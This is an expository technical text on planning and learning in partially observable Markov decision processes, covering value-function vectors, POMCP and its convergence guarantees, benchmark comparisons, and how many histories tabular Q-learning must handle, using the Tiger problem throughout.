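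With more steps left, complete plans take the place of single actions. A plan, or policy tree, gives a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. Suppose plan $p$ starts with action $a$ and continues with plan $p_o$ after observation $o$. Its value from hidden state $s$ is

$$v_p(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\sum_o O(s',a,o)\,v_{p_o}(s').$$

This gives a vector with one number for each hidden state. An agent with belief $b$ that follows the plan can expect $\sum_s b(s)\,v_p(s)$, which is linear in $b$ because the plan's instructions don't change with the belief. The optimal value is that of the best plan:

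$$V_t(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,v_p(s).$$

With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many plans of length $t$, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex.

For two steps of the Tiger problem without discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five plans are ever best. All of them start with listening:

| Second step | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when the probability of left is |
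|---|---|---|---|
| Open right after either growl | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |
| Open right after a left growl, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen after either growl | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Open left after a right growl, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Open left after either growl | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |

For example, if the tiger is on the left, the plan in the second row receives −1 for listening, then opens the right-hand door with probability 0.85 and otherwise listens again. Its expected reward is $-1 + 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 1 = 7.35$. At a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the plan's expected reward is $0.85 \times 7.35 - 0.15 \times 16.85 = 3.72$, which is higher than that of any other plan.

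Convexity means the value at a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of their values. In the two-step problem, the value is −2 when the agent is completely uncertain and 9 when it is certain which side the tiger is on. Information can't hurt an optimal agent, because if someone told it which of the two beliefs was right, it could ignore the message and do as well as before.

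### How the set of vectors grows

The number of plans grows extremely fast. Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1997), use the count

$$|A|^{(|\Omega|^t-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}.$$

The exponent is the number of points at which a plan must specify an action. The Tiger problem has 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans.

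A planner can discard most of these plans. No agent with a correct model would listen, hear the tiger on the left and then open the left door unless it already had strong evidence that the tiger was on the right. To test a plan, an algorithm solves a linear program to find a belief at which that plan has a higher value than all the others. If no such belief exists, the algorithm can discard the plan. The plan also isn't needed as part of a longer one, because some other continuation would always do at least as well.

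The planner therefore works backwards from the last step and prunes the set at each stage. If $n$ vectors remain from the previous stage, the next stage has $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$ candidates, because each candidate combines one action with one of the $n$ old plans for each observation. The five vectors in the two-step Tiger problem produce $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates for three steps, compared with 2,187 without pruning. But the number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of observations. With 15 observations, five vectors would produce about 92 billion candidates.

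Later algorithms avoid listing all the candidates. Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm starts with a few vectors and searches for a belief at which they underestimate the true value. It then adds the best vector for that belief and repeats until no such belief exists. Zhang and Liu's incremental pruning builds the candidates one observation at a time and discards useless partial combinations after each one. Zhang and Liu report that it has the same asymptotic complexity as the witness algorithm and is significantly faster in practice.

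Neither method helps if the final set is itself large. Kaelbling and colleagues found in the 1990s that the witness algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 hidden states and 15 observations. They also explain that an algorithm is unlikely to exist that always computes the next set in time polynomial in the size of the problem and of the old and new sets. Its existence would imply that NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently.

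With an infinite horizon, the optimal value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces, in which case no finite set of vectors represents it exactly. A planner can approximate it as closely as needed by computing the values for more steps. If two successive value functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every belief, a policy that looks one step ahead using the later one falls short of the optimal value by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that bound is 0.18.

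In some problems, the infinite-horizon value function has finitely many linear pieces. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, Sondik (1978) identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose costs are piecewise linear. The discounted Tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind. In Kaelbling and colleagues' calculation, the structure of the solution had stopped changing by the 56th step, and by the 105th, successive values were indistinguishable at the computer's precision.

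With such a solution, the agent can sometimes act without calculating beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues turn the solution into a graph in which each node gives an action and each observation determines the next node, so the agent only has to remember its current node. For the Tiger problem, the nodes count how many more times the agent has heard the tiger behind one door than the other. But some problems with only two hidden states require an unbounded counter for optimal behaviour, so no finite graph is enough.

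### Planning at selected beliefs

Point-based methods give up on finding every useful vector. They choose a finite set of beliefs, often by simulating runs of the problem, and keep at most one vector for each. To update the vector for a belief $b$, the planner does the following:

1. For each action and observation, it calculates the next belief and picks the old vector with the highest value there.
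2. For each action, it combines these vectors with the immediate rewards, which gives the vector of a longer plan.
3. It keeps the plan with the highest value at $b$.

The number of vectors can't exceed the number of chosen beliefs, however long the horizon. Each vector also gives a value at every other belief, so the method produces a policy for beliefs outside the set. If the first vectors don't overestimate the optimal value, later ones don't either, because each describes a plan the agent could carry out. The error comes from leaving out plans that are best only at beliefs far from the chosen ones.

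In the two-step Tiger problem, the beliefs for leads from −3 to 3 are enough to find all five useful vectors. A planner that used only the belief 0.5 would keep only the vector for "listen twice", so it would value certainty about the tiger's side at −2, when the correct value is 9.

Zhang and Liu approximate the problem instead of the value function. They imagine an oracle that gives the agent, at each step, a small region containing the hidden state. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP if each region contains one state, and remains the original POMDP if one region contains all the states. Regions of intermediate size trade some accuracy for speed. The approximation works best when the agent usually has a good idea of where it is without the oracle, like a robot that has just passed a landmark.

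### The price of using beliefs

Spaan restricts the belief conversion to model-based methods because the agent needs $T$ and $O$ to update its belief, and $R$ to calculate expected rewards. An inaccurate model can make the update fail. If the agent's model assumes perfect hearing, it assigns probability zero to hearing left and then right, so the formula divides by zero when this happens. A wrong starting belief can be less serious, because in some problems later observations correct it. Kara and Yüksel study this property as filter stability.

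Updating a belief can also take a lot of computation. If the hidden state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, a belief has about a million entries, and a direct calculation may need up to a trillion multiplications per step. Planners often approximate large beliefs with a sample of possible states, called particles.

With $|S|$ hidden states, a belief consists of $|S|-1$ free numbers, each between 0 and 1. The state space is therefore continuous, so a table with one entry per belief is impossible in general. If the sets of actions and observations are finite, only finitely many beliefs are reachable from a given start in a fixed number of steps, but there can be as many of them as there are histories, as the moving tiger example shows.

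The conversion doesn't make optimal planning easy either. Complexity theorists ask whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward, and how the time to answer grows with the size of the problem's description. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, analysed this for visible and partly hidden states. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, dealt with partly hidden states and infinite horizons. Together, their results are:

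| Horizon | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Infinite, discounted | P-complete | Undecidable |
| Infinite, average reward | P-complete | Undecidable |

P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, though probably not ones that run much faster on many processors. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE, which would also imply P = NP.

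The PSPACE result applies when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the description. A planner can then search the tree of histories one branch at a time, which takes little memory, but the number of branches is exponential. Polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs don't help, because their running time depends on the number of states, and the belief MDP has infinitely many. The result is about the worst case, and particular POMDPs, such as the Tiger problem, can be easy. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) examines how the difficulty changes with the observability of the state, the compactness of the description and the type of policy.

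Undecidable means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every POMDP, even with unlimited time and memory. This holds for discounted problems even though a planner can approximate their optimal value to any precision, because the question is whether that value reaches an exact threshold. If the value is above or below the threshold, however slightly, a close enough approximation will eventually show which. If the two are equal, every approximation leaves both answers possible, and no general method can determine when to stop. A planner that accepts an error of 0.01 in a discounted problem can always finish, although it may take exponentially long. Without discounting, rewards in the distant future count as much as early ones, so cutting the problem off after a fixed number of steps no longer guarantees a small error.

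## Solving the converted problem by sampling, and when convergence is guaranteed

When exact planning over beliefs is impractical, an agent can use sampling instead. It can run Q-learning on the history MDP by acting in the world. If it has a simulator, it can also plan by simulating possible futures from its current history. Convergence results for ordinary MDPs apply to both methods, but only if the horizon is bounded and, for Q-learning, the agent can restart.

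### Q-learning with an entry for every history

The agent keeps an estimate $Q(h,a)$ for each history and action. When it takes $a$ after $h$, receives $r$ and observes $o$, it moves this estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(hao,a')$, as in ordinary Q-learning.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under four conditions:

- The problem is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
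- The rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ at successive tries satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$.

The condition on the sum ensures that the influence of the initial estimate fades to zero. With $\alpha_i = 1/(i+1)^2$, for example, the sum is finite, and half of the initial estimate remains in the entry forever. The condition on the squares makes random fluctuations die out. A constant rate of 0.1 violates it, so each update keeps moving the entry a tenth of the way to the new target. The rate $\alpha_i = 1/i$ meets both conditions and makes the entry a plain average of the targets so far.

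The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), and the deck has the newest card on top. To take action $a$ in state $x$, a player goes down the deck to the first card for $x$ and $a$. With probability $\alpha$, the learning rate for that experience, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. Otherwise the player looks for the next matching card. If the player reaches the bottom of the deck, the game ends and the player receives the initial table entry. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table always contains the exact optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones, so its optimal values approach $Q^*$.

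This last step works only if all the cards for the same state and action are samples from the same distribution. This is true when the state is the full history, whatever the agent's policy was at the time, but it may not be when the state is only the latest observation, because the distribution can then change with the agent's behaviour.

A history that omits rewards can be an inadequate state for an agent that uses past rewards to choose actions, as Q-learning does. Q-learning avoids this problem if each episode starts with a fresh draw of the hidden state. Within an episode, each update changes the entry for a history the agent has already left and can't return to before the next episode. The agent's choices therefore depend only on rewards from earlier episodes, which carry no information about the current hidden state.

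When the last step is fixed, we can also see convergence by working backward from it. At the last step, the target is just the reward, so the entry for each history and action converges to the expected reward. One step earlier, the target is a reward plus the discounted value of an entry that is itself converging, so this entry converges too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the empty history.

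### Why the agent has to start again

Learning from one unending run violates the condition that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, because the agent's history gets longer at every step and never recurs. The agent therefore updates each entry at most once. The entry for opening the right door after "listen, left" would combine the initial estimate with a single outcome, based on a reward of either +10 or −100 rather than the expected reward of −6.5. The agent couldn't use this entry anyway, because it will never have that history again.

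A set of lecture notes also called *Q-Learning* assumes that the agent's states and actions settle into a steady-state distribution in which every state-action pair has positive probability, but histories have no such distribution in a single unending run.

Dividing learning into episodes solves this problem. Each episode starts from the empty history, with the hidden state drawn from the same starting distribution, and lasts at most $H$ steps, so there are finitely many histories. If the agent picks a random action with some fixed probability at each step, it tries every action after every possible history in infinitely many episodes. Watkins and Dayan's theorem then applies unchanged to the history MDP. For a discounted problem that never ends, stopping after $H$ steps changes the values by at most $\gamma^H R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward.

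An agent that controls a robot or treats a patient often can't restart, as it could in a video game. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour study an agent that has to learn in one continuous run. Instead of restarting, the agent uses a homing strategy, a way of acting that brings it to approximately the same distribution over hidden states wherever it started. In the Tiger problem, opening a door does this exactly. They show that acting at random, with occasional pauses, is a homing strategy in every POMDP where each hidden state is reachable from every other. Repeating a homing strategy brings the resulting distributions closer together. If one application leaves a difference of at most 1/2 between the distributions reached from any two starting beliefs, ten applications leave at most $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001.

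The agent alternates between homing and trying out $t$-step plans, starting a new history after each homing period. As $t$ grows, the fraction of time it spends homing shrinks in proportion to $(\log t)/t$, and its average reward approaches the optimum. The number of steps this takes doesn't depend on the number of hidden states, but in the faster of the two algorithms it still grows exponentially with the time the optimal policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward.

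### Planning from the current history

Q-learning has to learn about every history the agent might have, but a planner with a simulator can concentrate on those that could follow the current one. Silver and Veness built such a planner by adapting UCT, a 2006 method that searches a tree of states by simulation. Their version, PO-UCT, searches a tree of histories. For each history $h$ in the tree, it stores the number of visits $N(h)$ and, for each action $a$ after $h$, the number of tries $N(ha)$ and the average return $V(ha)$ that followed.

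One simulation has five steps:

1. The planner draws a hidden state $s$ from the belief at the agent's current history.
2. At a history $h$ in the tree, it picks the action with the largest value of
$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$
3. It gives $s$ and $a$ to the simulator, which returns a new hidden state $s'$, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. The planner moves to $hao$. If this history is in the tree, it returns to step 2 with $s'$ as the hidden state.
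4. If $hao$ isn't in the tree, the planner adds it. This is the only history it adds in this simulation. It then finishes the run with a simple policy, such as choosing at random, until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. This part of the run is called the rollout.
5. It goes back along the path. At each history in the tree, it calculates the discounted return $R$ from that point on, adds one to $N(h)$ and $N(ha)$, and updates the average: $V(ha) \leftarrow V(ha) + (R - V(ha))/N(ha)$.

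The square root in step 2 is an exploration bonus, which is largest for actions the planner has rarely tried. Suppose the planner has run 100 simulations from the empty history of the Tiger problem, with $c = 110$:

| Action | Tries | Average return | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 80 | 1.5 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Open left | 10 | −40 | 74.6 | 34.6 |
| Open right | 10 | −48 | 74.6 | 26.6 |

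The next simulation opens the left door, even though listening has a much better average, because ten tries are weak evidence when rewards range from −100 to +10. If the left door's average stays at −40, the planner will switch back to listening after three more tries.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, ignoring the bonus. It then receives a real observation, and the matching history becomes the new root of the tree. The planner keeps the statistics below this history and deletes the other branches, which are now impossible.

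### Why a simulator of hidden states is enough

PO-UCT searches the history MDP, but its simulator only has to model how hidden states change and what observations and rewards they produce. This works because the planner chooses actions using $N$ and $V$, which are stored for each history. Two simulations with the tiger on different sides use the same statistics as long as they have produced the same growls. If the planner chose actions according to the hidden state instead, it would open the correct door every time, and listening would appear useless.

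Actions depend only on the history, so Silver and Veness's two lemmas apply and PO-UCT is equivalent to running UCT on the history MDP. Running UCT on the belief MDP would instead require a Bayesian update at every simulated step.

The same approach can handle uncertainty about the model. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added counts of past transitions and observations to the hidden state, so that each simulation starts with a sampled state and a sampled set of counts. In one version, the planner draws a complete set of transition and observation probabilities at the start of each simulation and keeps it throughout, which avoids copying and updating the counts. Katt and colleagues justify this as Silver and Veness do, by showing that the simulated histories have the right distribution in the limit of many simulations.

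### Representing the belief with particles

PO-UCT still needs a belief from which to draw the first hidden state. Silver and Veness's full algorithm, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), approximates this belief with particles. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the estimated probability is 0.85.

After a real action $a$ and observation $o$, the planner can update its particles by picking one at random, simulating $a$ from it, and keeping the resulting state only if the simulated observation is also $o$. It repeats this until it has enough particles. This requires no formula for the observation probabilities, but it takes longer when $o$ is unlikely. For example, if the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, a growl on the right has probability 0.255, so collecting 1,000 new particles takes about 3,900 simulated steps.

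POMCP reduces this work by reusing the tree search. Whenever a simulation passes through a history, the planner stores the simulated hidden state there. If the agent later reaches that history, the planner uses the stored states as particles.

With a finite number of particles, the collection can lose a state that is still possible. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem listens five times and hears the tiger on the left each time. The probability that the tiger is on the right is now 0.00017, so a collection of 1,000 particles probably contains none with the tiger there. If the next five growls come from the right, the true belief returns to 0.5. But the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens, so no simulation can produce a particle with the tiger on the right from one with it on the left. The planner would still assign probability 1 to the tiger being on the left.

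Silver and Veness's remedy is to add altered copies of existing particles. In Battleship, they swapped ships of different sizes or moved ships to new legal positions. In a version of Pac-Man, they moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it agreed with the last observation. This keeps the collection varied, but the altered particles don't generally follow the correct probabilities.

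### What the convergence theorem covers

Silver and Veness's Theorem 1 states that, for a suitable $c$, the value estimates of PO-UCT converge in probability to $V^*(h)$ for every history $h$ that begins with the current one. As the number of visits grows, the bias, $\mathbb{E}[V(h) - V^*(h)]$, is of order

$$\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h)}.$$

The theorem assumes that the horizon is finite and that the planner draws its starting states from the true belief. Silver and Veness say that the result extends to infinite horizons in the same way as for UCT.

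The bias comes from exploration, because $V(h)$ averages over all simulations from $h$, including those in which the planner tried inferior actions. In the standard analysis of the exploration bonus, the number of such tries grows like $\log N(h)$, so they make up a shrinking fraction of the total. As $N(h)$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000 visits, $\log N(h)/N(h)$ falls by a factor of 7.5.

This rate alone does not show how accurate a single search will be, because bias is only the average error. A single search also has random error, and *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that this shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. The rate also depends on visits to a particular history, which can be few even when there are many simulations in total. If 100,000 simulations of the Tiger problem all began with ten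 listens, they would be spread over 1,024 growl sequences, with an average of 98 visits each. Small samples are especially misleading when large losses are rare. After a single growl on the left, opening the right door is worth −6.5 on average, but there is about a one-in-five chance that ten tries would all return +10.

The theorem also doesn't cover POMCP with a fixed number of particles. The particle belief approaches the true belief as the number of particles goes to infinity, but if no particles remain for a possible state, more simulations only improve the solution for a belief that wrongly excludes that state.

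Silver and Veness rely on the 2006 convergence proof for UCT, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found to be incomplete in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The logarithm in the bonus comes from problems in which each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the return from an action depends on choices further down, which change as the search continues. The 2006 proof requires large deviations from the average to become exponentially unlikely, but this generally fails even in the simpler setting without a tree.

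Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to $N(h)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(ha)}$. Its numerator grows faster than the original's, so the planner explores more. After 10,000 visits to $h$, $N(h)^{1/4}$ is 10, while $\sqrt{\log N(h)}$ is about 3. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) describes their result as applying to deterministic environments and extends the analysis to random transitions. POMDPs need this extension even if the hidden world is deterministic, because the next history depends on an observation that the planner can't predict.

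Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, put the new bonus into POMCP and proved a guarantee for a finite number of simulations. In its simplest form, the probability that the estimate at the root is wrong by more than $z/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations is at most $2\beta z^{-\xi}$, for constants $\beta$ and $\xi$ and any $z \ge 1$. The constant $\beta$ depends partly on the horizon, the number of actions and the gap between the best and second-best action. The theorem requires a minimum probability for every observation that can occur. It also requires a fixed horizon, and the infinite-horizon case remains open.

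Such guarantees can be too loose to help in practice. Kong and Indelman calculated one for a related planner on a small navigation problem, using 5,000 simulations to plan three steps ahead. With 90% confidence, the error was at most 2.02. But rewards in this problem are between 0 and 1, so by their formula a three-step plan can be worth at most 2.85.

### How POMCP performed in 2010

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three problems, with up to 1,000 runs of each setting. They estimated $c$ from the spread of returns in trial runs. For comparison, they tested a planner without a tree, which tries each action equally often, follows each try with a rollout and picks the action with the highest average return.

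In rocksample$(n,k)$, a robot on an $n \times n$ grid has to find out which of $k$ rocks are valuable, using a noisy sensor, then collect those and leave. These are the average discounted rewards:

| | (7, 8) | (11, 11) | (15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 12,544 | 247,808 | 7,372,800 |
| SARSOP, about 1,000 seconds in advance | 21.39 | 21.56 | could not run |
| POMCP, 1 second per action | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |
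| Rollouts without a tree, 1 second per action | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |

SARSOP is a point-based planner that works out its policy before the agent starts. It used a compact description of the probabilities, while POMCP used only a simulator. With 4 seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle problem. These POMCP results also relied on some expert knowledge, because Silver and Veness set the planner to favour sampling rocks with more good readings than bad ones.

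The other two problems were too large for the full-width planners of the time, which consider every possible action, observation and next state. Silver and Veness varied the number of simulations per move up to about 100,000, which took around a second. Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid has about $10^{18}$ hidden states and 100 actions. On average, POMCP sank all the ships over 50 moves sooner than random play. But it performed only slightly better than plain rollouts without the tree, which Silver and Veness attribute to small differences between the actions' values and highly variable returns.

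Pocman is a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, in which the player can only see along corridors, hear nearby ghosts, feel adjacent walls and smell nearby food. Without expert knowledge, POMCP had an average undiscounted return of 260, compared with 130 for rollouts without a tree. With a rule for avoiding ghosts, or chasing them after eating a power pill, POMCP averaged over 300 and rollouts without a tree averaged 230. The tree therefore improved the return more without this rule.

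### Online planners in 2025 and 2026

Newer planners do somewhat better on the same rocksample problems. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the best online planner was DESPOT, which searches a tree built from a fixed set of sampled scenarios. With 3 seconds per action, DESPOT scored 21.08, 20.55 and 18.32. These scores are slightly higher than POMCP's 2010 results on the two smaller problems and 3 points higher on the largest, although the computers, time limits and prior knowledge were different.

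The differences are much larger on harder problems. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) introduced VOPP, a planner that runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. It still builds a tree of histories, but it picks actions at random, favouring those that look better, instead of maximising a value plus a bonus. Parallel simulations therefore don't have to wait for each other's updates.

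They compared four planners on a rocksample problem with two robots, 20 rocks and 625 joint actions, and on a navigation problem with $169 \times 2^{124}$ hidden states:

| Planner | Rocks, 0.01 s per step | Rocks, 1 s per step | Navigation, 1 s per step | Reached the goal in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 31.1 | 58.8 | 11.9 | 94% |
| HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 47.9 | 9.3 | 77% |
| DESPOT | 10.4 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 75% |
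| POMCP | −588.3 | 6.7 | −0.5 | 21% |

Even with 10 seconds per step, POMCP scored only 10.3 on the rock problem. A likely reason is that POMCP has to try each of the 625 actions once at a history before it can favour the promising ones. The comparison is by time rather than by number of simulations, and VOPP and HyP-DESPOT used a graphics processor while the others didn't. VOPP also handled a version with 50 rocks and 3,025 actions, on which the available implementations of the other planners crashed.

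POMCP can also fail on small problems if the benefit of gathering information comes only later. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) tested several planners on an active-sensing task in which the optimal policy scores 7.45. POMCP scored 5.47 with 768 simulator steps per decision and 5.52 with 3,072. QMDP, which assigns no value to gathering information because it assumes the hidden state will become visible after the next action, scored about the same, at 5.54. A planner that searched two steps ahead using particle beliefs scored 7.18 with 2,688 simulator steps. On a variant of the Tiger problem, QMDP was already optimal and all the planners scored within 0.06 of it.

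In the Tiger experiments of *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), POMCP succeeded in 89.3% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the paper's planning baseline. Its average reward was −3.42, compared with the baseline's +5.48, because each mistake carries a large penalty.

Long horizons also make planning difficult, because random rollouts rarely reach a distant goal. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) reports that POMCP failed to solve a two-dimensional maze in any of 30 runs. It also reports that all variants of its own planner, which rapidly samples useful states to head for, substantially outperformed the baselines.

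*Vec-QMDP* (2026) points out that graphics processors lose efficiency when parallel simulations take different branches of the code, as often happens when an agent interacts with others. It proposes a planner for autonomous driving that runs on ordinary processors instead. All these planners need a simulator. *VOiLA* (2026) uses diffusion models, a type of generative neural network, to learn simulators from data, and combines them with VOPP-style planning.

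## Counting the histories, the samples and the storage

With restarts, Q-learning on the history MDP converges, but only as the number of times it tries each action after each history goes to infinity. The number of histories therefore affects both the size of the table and the time needed to fill it with accurate values.

### The size of the table

Each step adds one action and one observation to the history, so every history has $|A||\Omega|$ possible continuations. Starting from the empty history, the number of possible histories after $t$ steps is

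$$(|A|\,|\Omega|)^t.$$

If the agent also observes something before its first action, the count is $|\Omega|$ times as large. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses this convention.

The Tiger problem has three actions and two growls, which gives $6^t$ histories. For each one, a Q-learning table holds three values, one per action. At 8 bytes per value, a history takes 24 bytes:

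| Steps | Histories of that length | Table for those histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 144 bytes |
| 5 | 7,776 | 187 kB |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 1.5 GB |
| 12 | 2,176,782,336 | 52 GB |
| 20 | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 88 million GB |

Adding all the shorter histories makes the table about a fifth larger.

A single history takes little memory. A ten-step Tiger history fits in 26 bits, and Zhang and Liu point out that the memory for one history grows only linearly with time. Storing separate values for every history the agent might have takes much more. Most of these values are duplicates, because the 60 million ten-step histories lead to only 21 beliefs. A table with one row per belief would take 504 bytes.

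An agent can save space by adding a history to the table only when it first reaches that history. A ten-step episode adds at most ten histories, so the values from a million episodes take at most 240 MB, plus space for the labels. The table then grows with the agent's experience instead of with the number of possible histories, but it has no values for histories the agent hasn't reached.

### Waiting for a particular history

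Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem picks each action uniformly at random. How many episodes does it take, on average, to get one in which the agent's first ten actions are all to listen and it hears the tiger on the left every time?

The agent chooses to listen ten times with probability $(1/3)^{10} = 1/59{,}049$. If the tiger is on the left, all ten growls come from the left with probability $0.85^{10} = 0.197$. If it is on the right, the probability is $0.15^{10}$, which is negligible. Each side is equally likely, so the probability of the whole history is

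$$\frac{1}{59{,}049} \times \frac{0.85^{10} + 0.15^{10}}{2} = \frac{0.0984}{59{,}049} \approx \frac{1}{600{,}000}.$$

Now take ten listens with five growls on each side, in one particular order. Wherever the tiger is, the agent hears it correctly five times and wrongly five times, so the probability is

$$\frac{1}{59{,}049} \times 0.85^5 \times 0.15^5 = \frac{0.0000337}{59{,}049} \approx \frac{1}{1.75 \text{ billion}}.$$

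At one episode per minute, a robot would wait about 14 months to see the first history and 3,300 years to see the second. Five growls on each side can occur in 252 orders, and seeing every order at least once would take 10.7 billion episodes on average.

The second history leaves the agent with a belief of 0.5, as at the start. After ten random actions, the agent has this belief in more than two thirds of episodes, because opening a door always resets the belief to 0.5. A learner with a table of histories can't use any of those episodes to fill in the entry for this sequence of growls.

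### From the first visit to an accurate value

One visit is rarely enough, because rewards are noisy. At a belief of 0.5, the reward for opening the right door averages −45, with a standard deviation of 55. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10 takes about 30 tries, which is enough to show that listening is better. A standard error of 1 takes 3,025 tries.

The agent opens the right door on only a third of its visits, so for the history with five growls on each side, 30 tries take about 160 billion episodes and 3,025 tries take about 16 trillion.

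Learning is also slow because rewards have to travel back through the tree. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a ten-step history, and all entries start at zero. In the first episode, Q-learning changes only the entry for the last action. Each repeat of the path can carry the reward back one more step, so it takes at least ten episodes to affect the first action's entry. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, that entry has reached only 55% of the reward after 100 episodes along this path. In an ordinary MDP, episodes that reached the same states by other routes would also help, but in a tree an episode helps only if it begins with the same actions and observations. Updating the entries in reverse order after each episode, or using the whole return as POMCP does, shortens this delay but doesn't make rare histories more common.

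Theoretical guarantees show the same dependence on the number of histories. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the number of episodes needed to learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in a tabular MDP as roughly

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. Replacing the Tiger problem's two hidden states with 60 million histories multiplies this by 30 million. The formula is for the hardest MDPs of a given size, so a particular tree of histories may be easier. Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems*, make the general point that any learning algorithm for MDPs can use histories as states, but that its error then depends exponentially on the horizon.

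Even-Dar and colleagues' faster algorithm, which learns without resets, estimates the probabilities of all $t$-step histories by acting at random. They show that this takes on the order of $(|A||\Omega|)^{4t}/\varepsilon^2$ runs, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent is $4t$ because the algorithm estimates each probability to within $\varepsilon/(|A||\Omega|)^{2t}$, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error. For ten steps of the Tiger problem, the numerator is $6^{40}$, or about $10^{31}$. This is an upper bound, so fewer runs may be enough. Their simpler algorithm tests every policy separately, and the number of policies is doubly exponential in $t$.

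### Possible and reachable histories

The formula $(|A||\Omega|)^t$ counts every sequence of actions and observations, including those that can't occur. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) separates the set of all histories from the admissible ones, which can occur from a given starting distribution. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* notes that if no policy can reach a history, the belief assigned to it doesn't affect the values from the start.

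In the Tiger problem, all 60 million ten-step histories are reachable, because either growl is possible after any action. If the agent heard perfectly, all the growls heard by listening between two door openings would come from the same side, so only 2 of the 1,024 sequences of ten listens could occur. But the total number of reachable histories would fall only to 38 million, because opening a door would still produce a random growl.

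Fixing a deterministic policy reduces the number of reachable histories much further, to at most $|\Omega|^t$, because the policy allows only one action after each history. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) defines this policy-dependent set separately. The optimal Tiger policy can produce 1,024 ten-step histories, about one in 59,000 of those possible. In the T-maze, an agent that walks straight to the junction can have only two histories of each length, one for each road sign.

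An agent therefore doesn't need accurate values everywhere. Mustakim and Lehnert bound the loss from histories it never saw during training. If the agent acts optimally after every history it did see, its expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{d_{\text{unk}}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $d_{\text{unk}}$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in unseen histories. The bound holds whether we measure this share under the learned policy or the optimal one.

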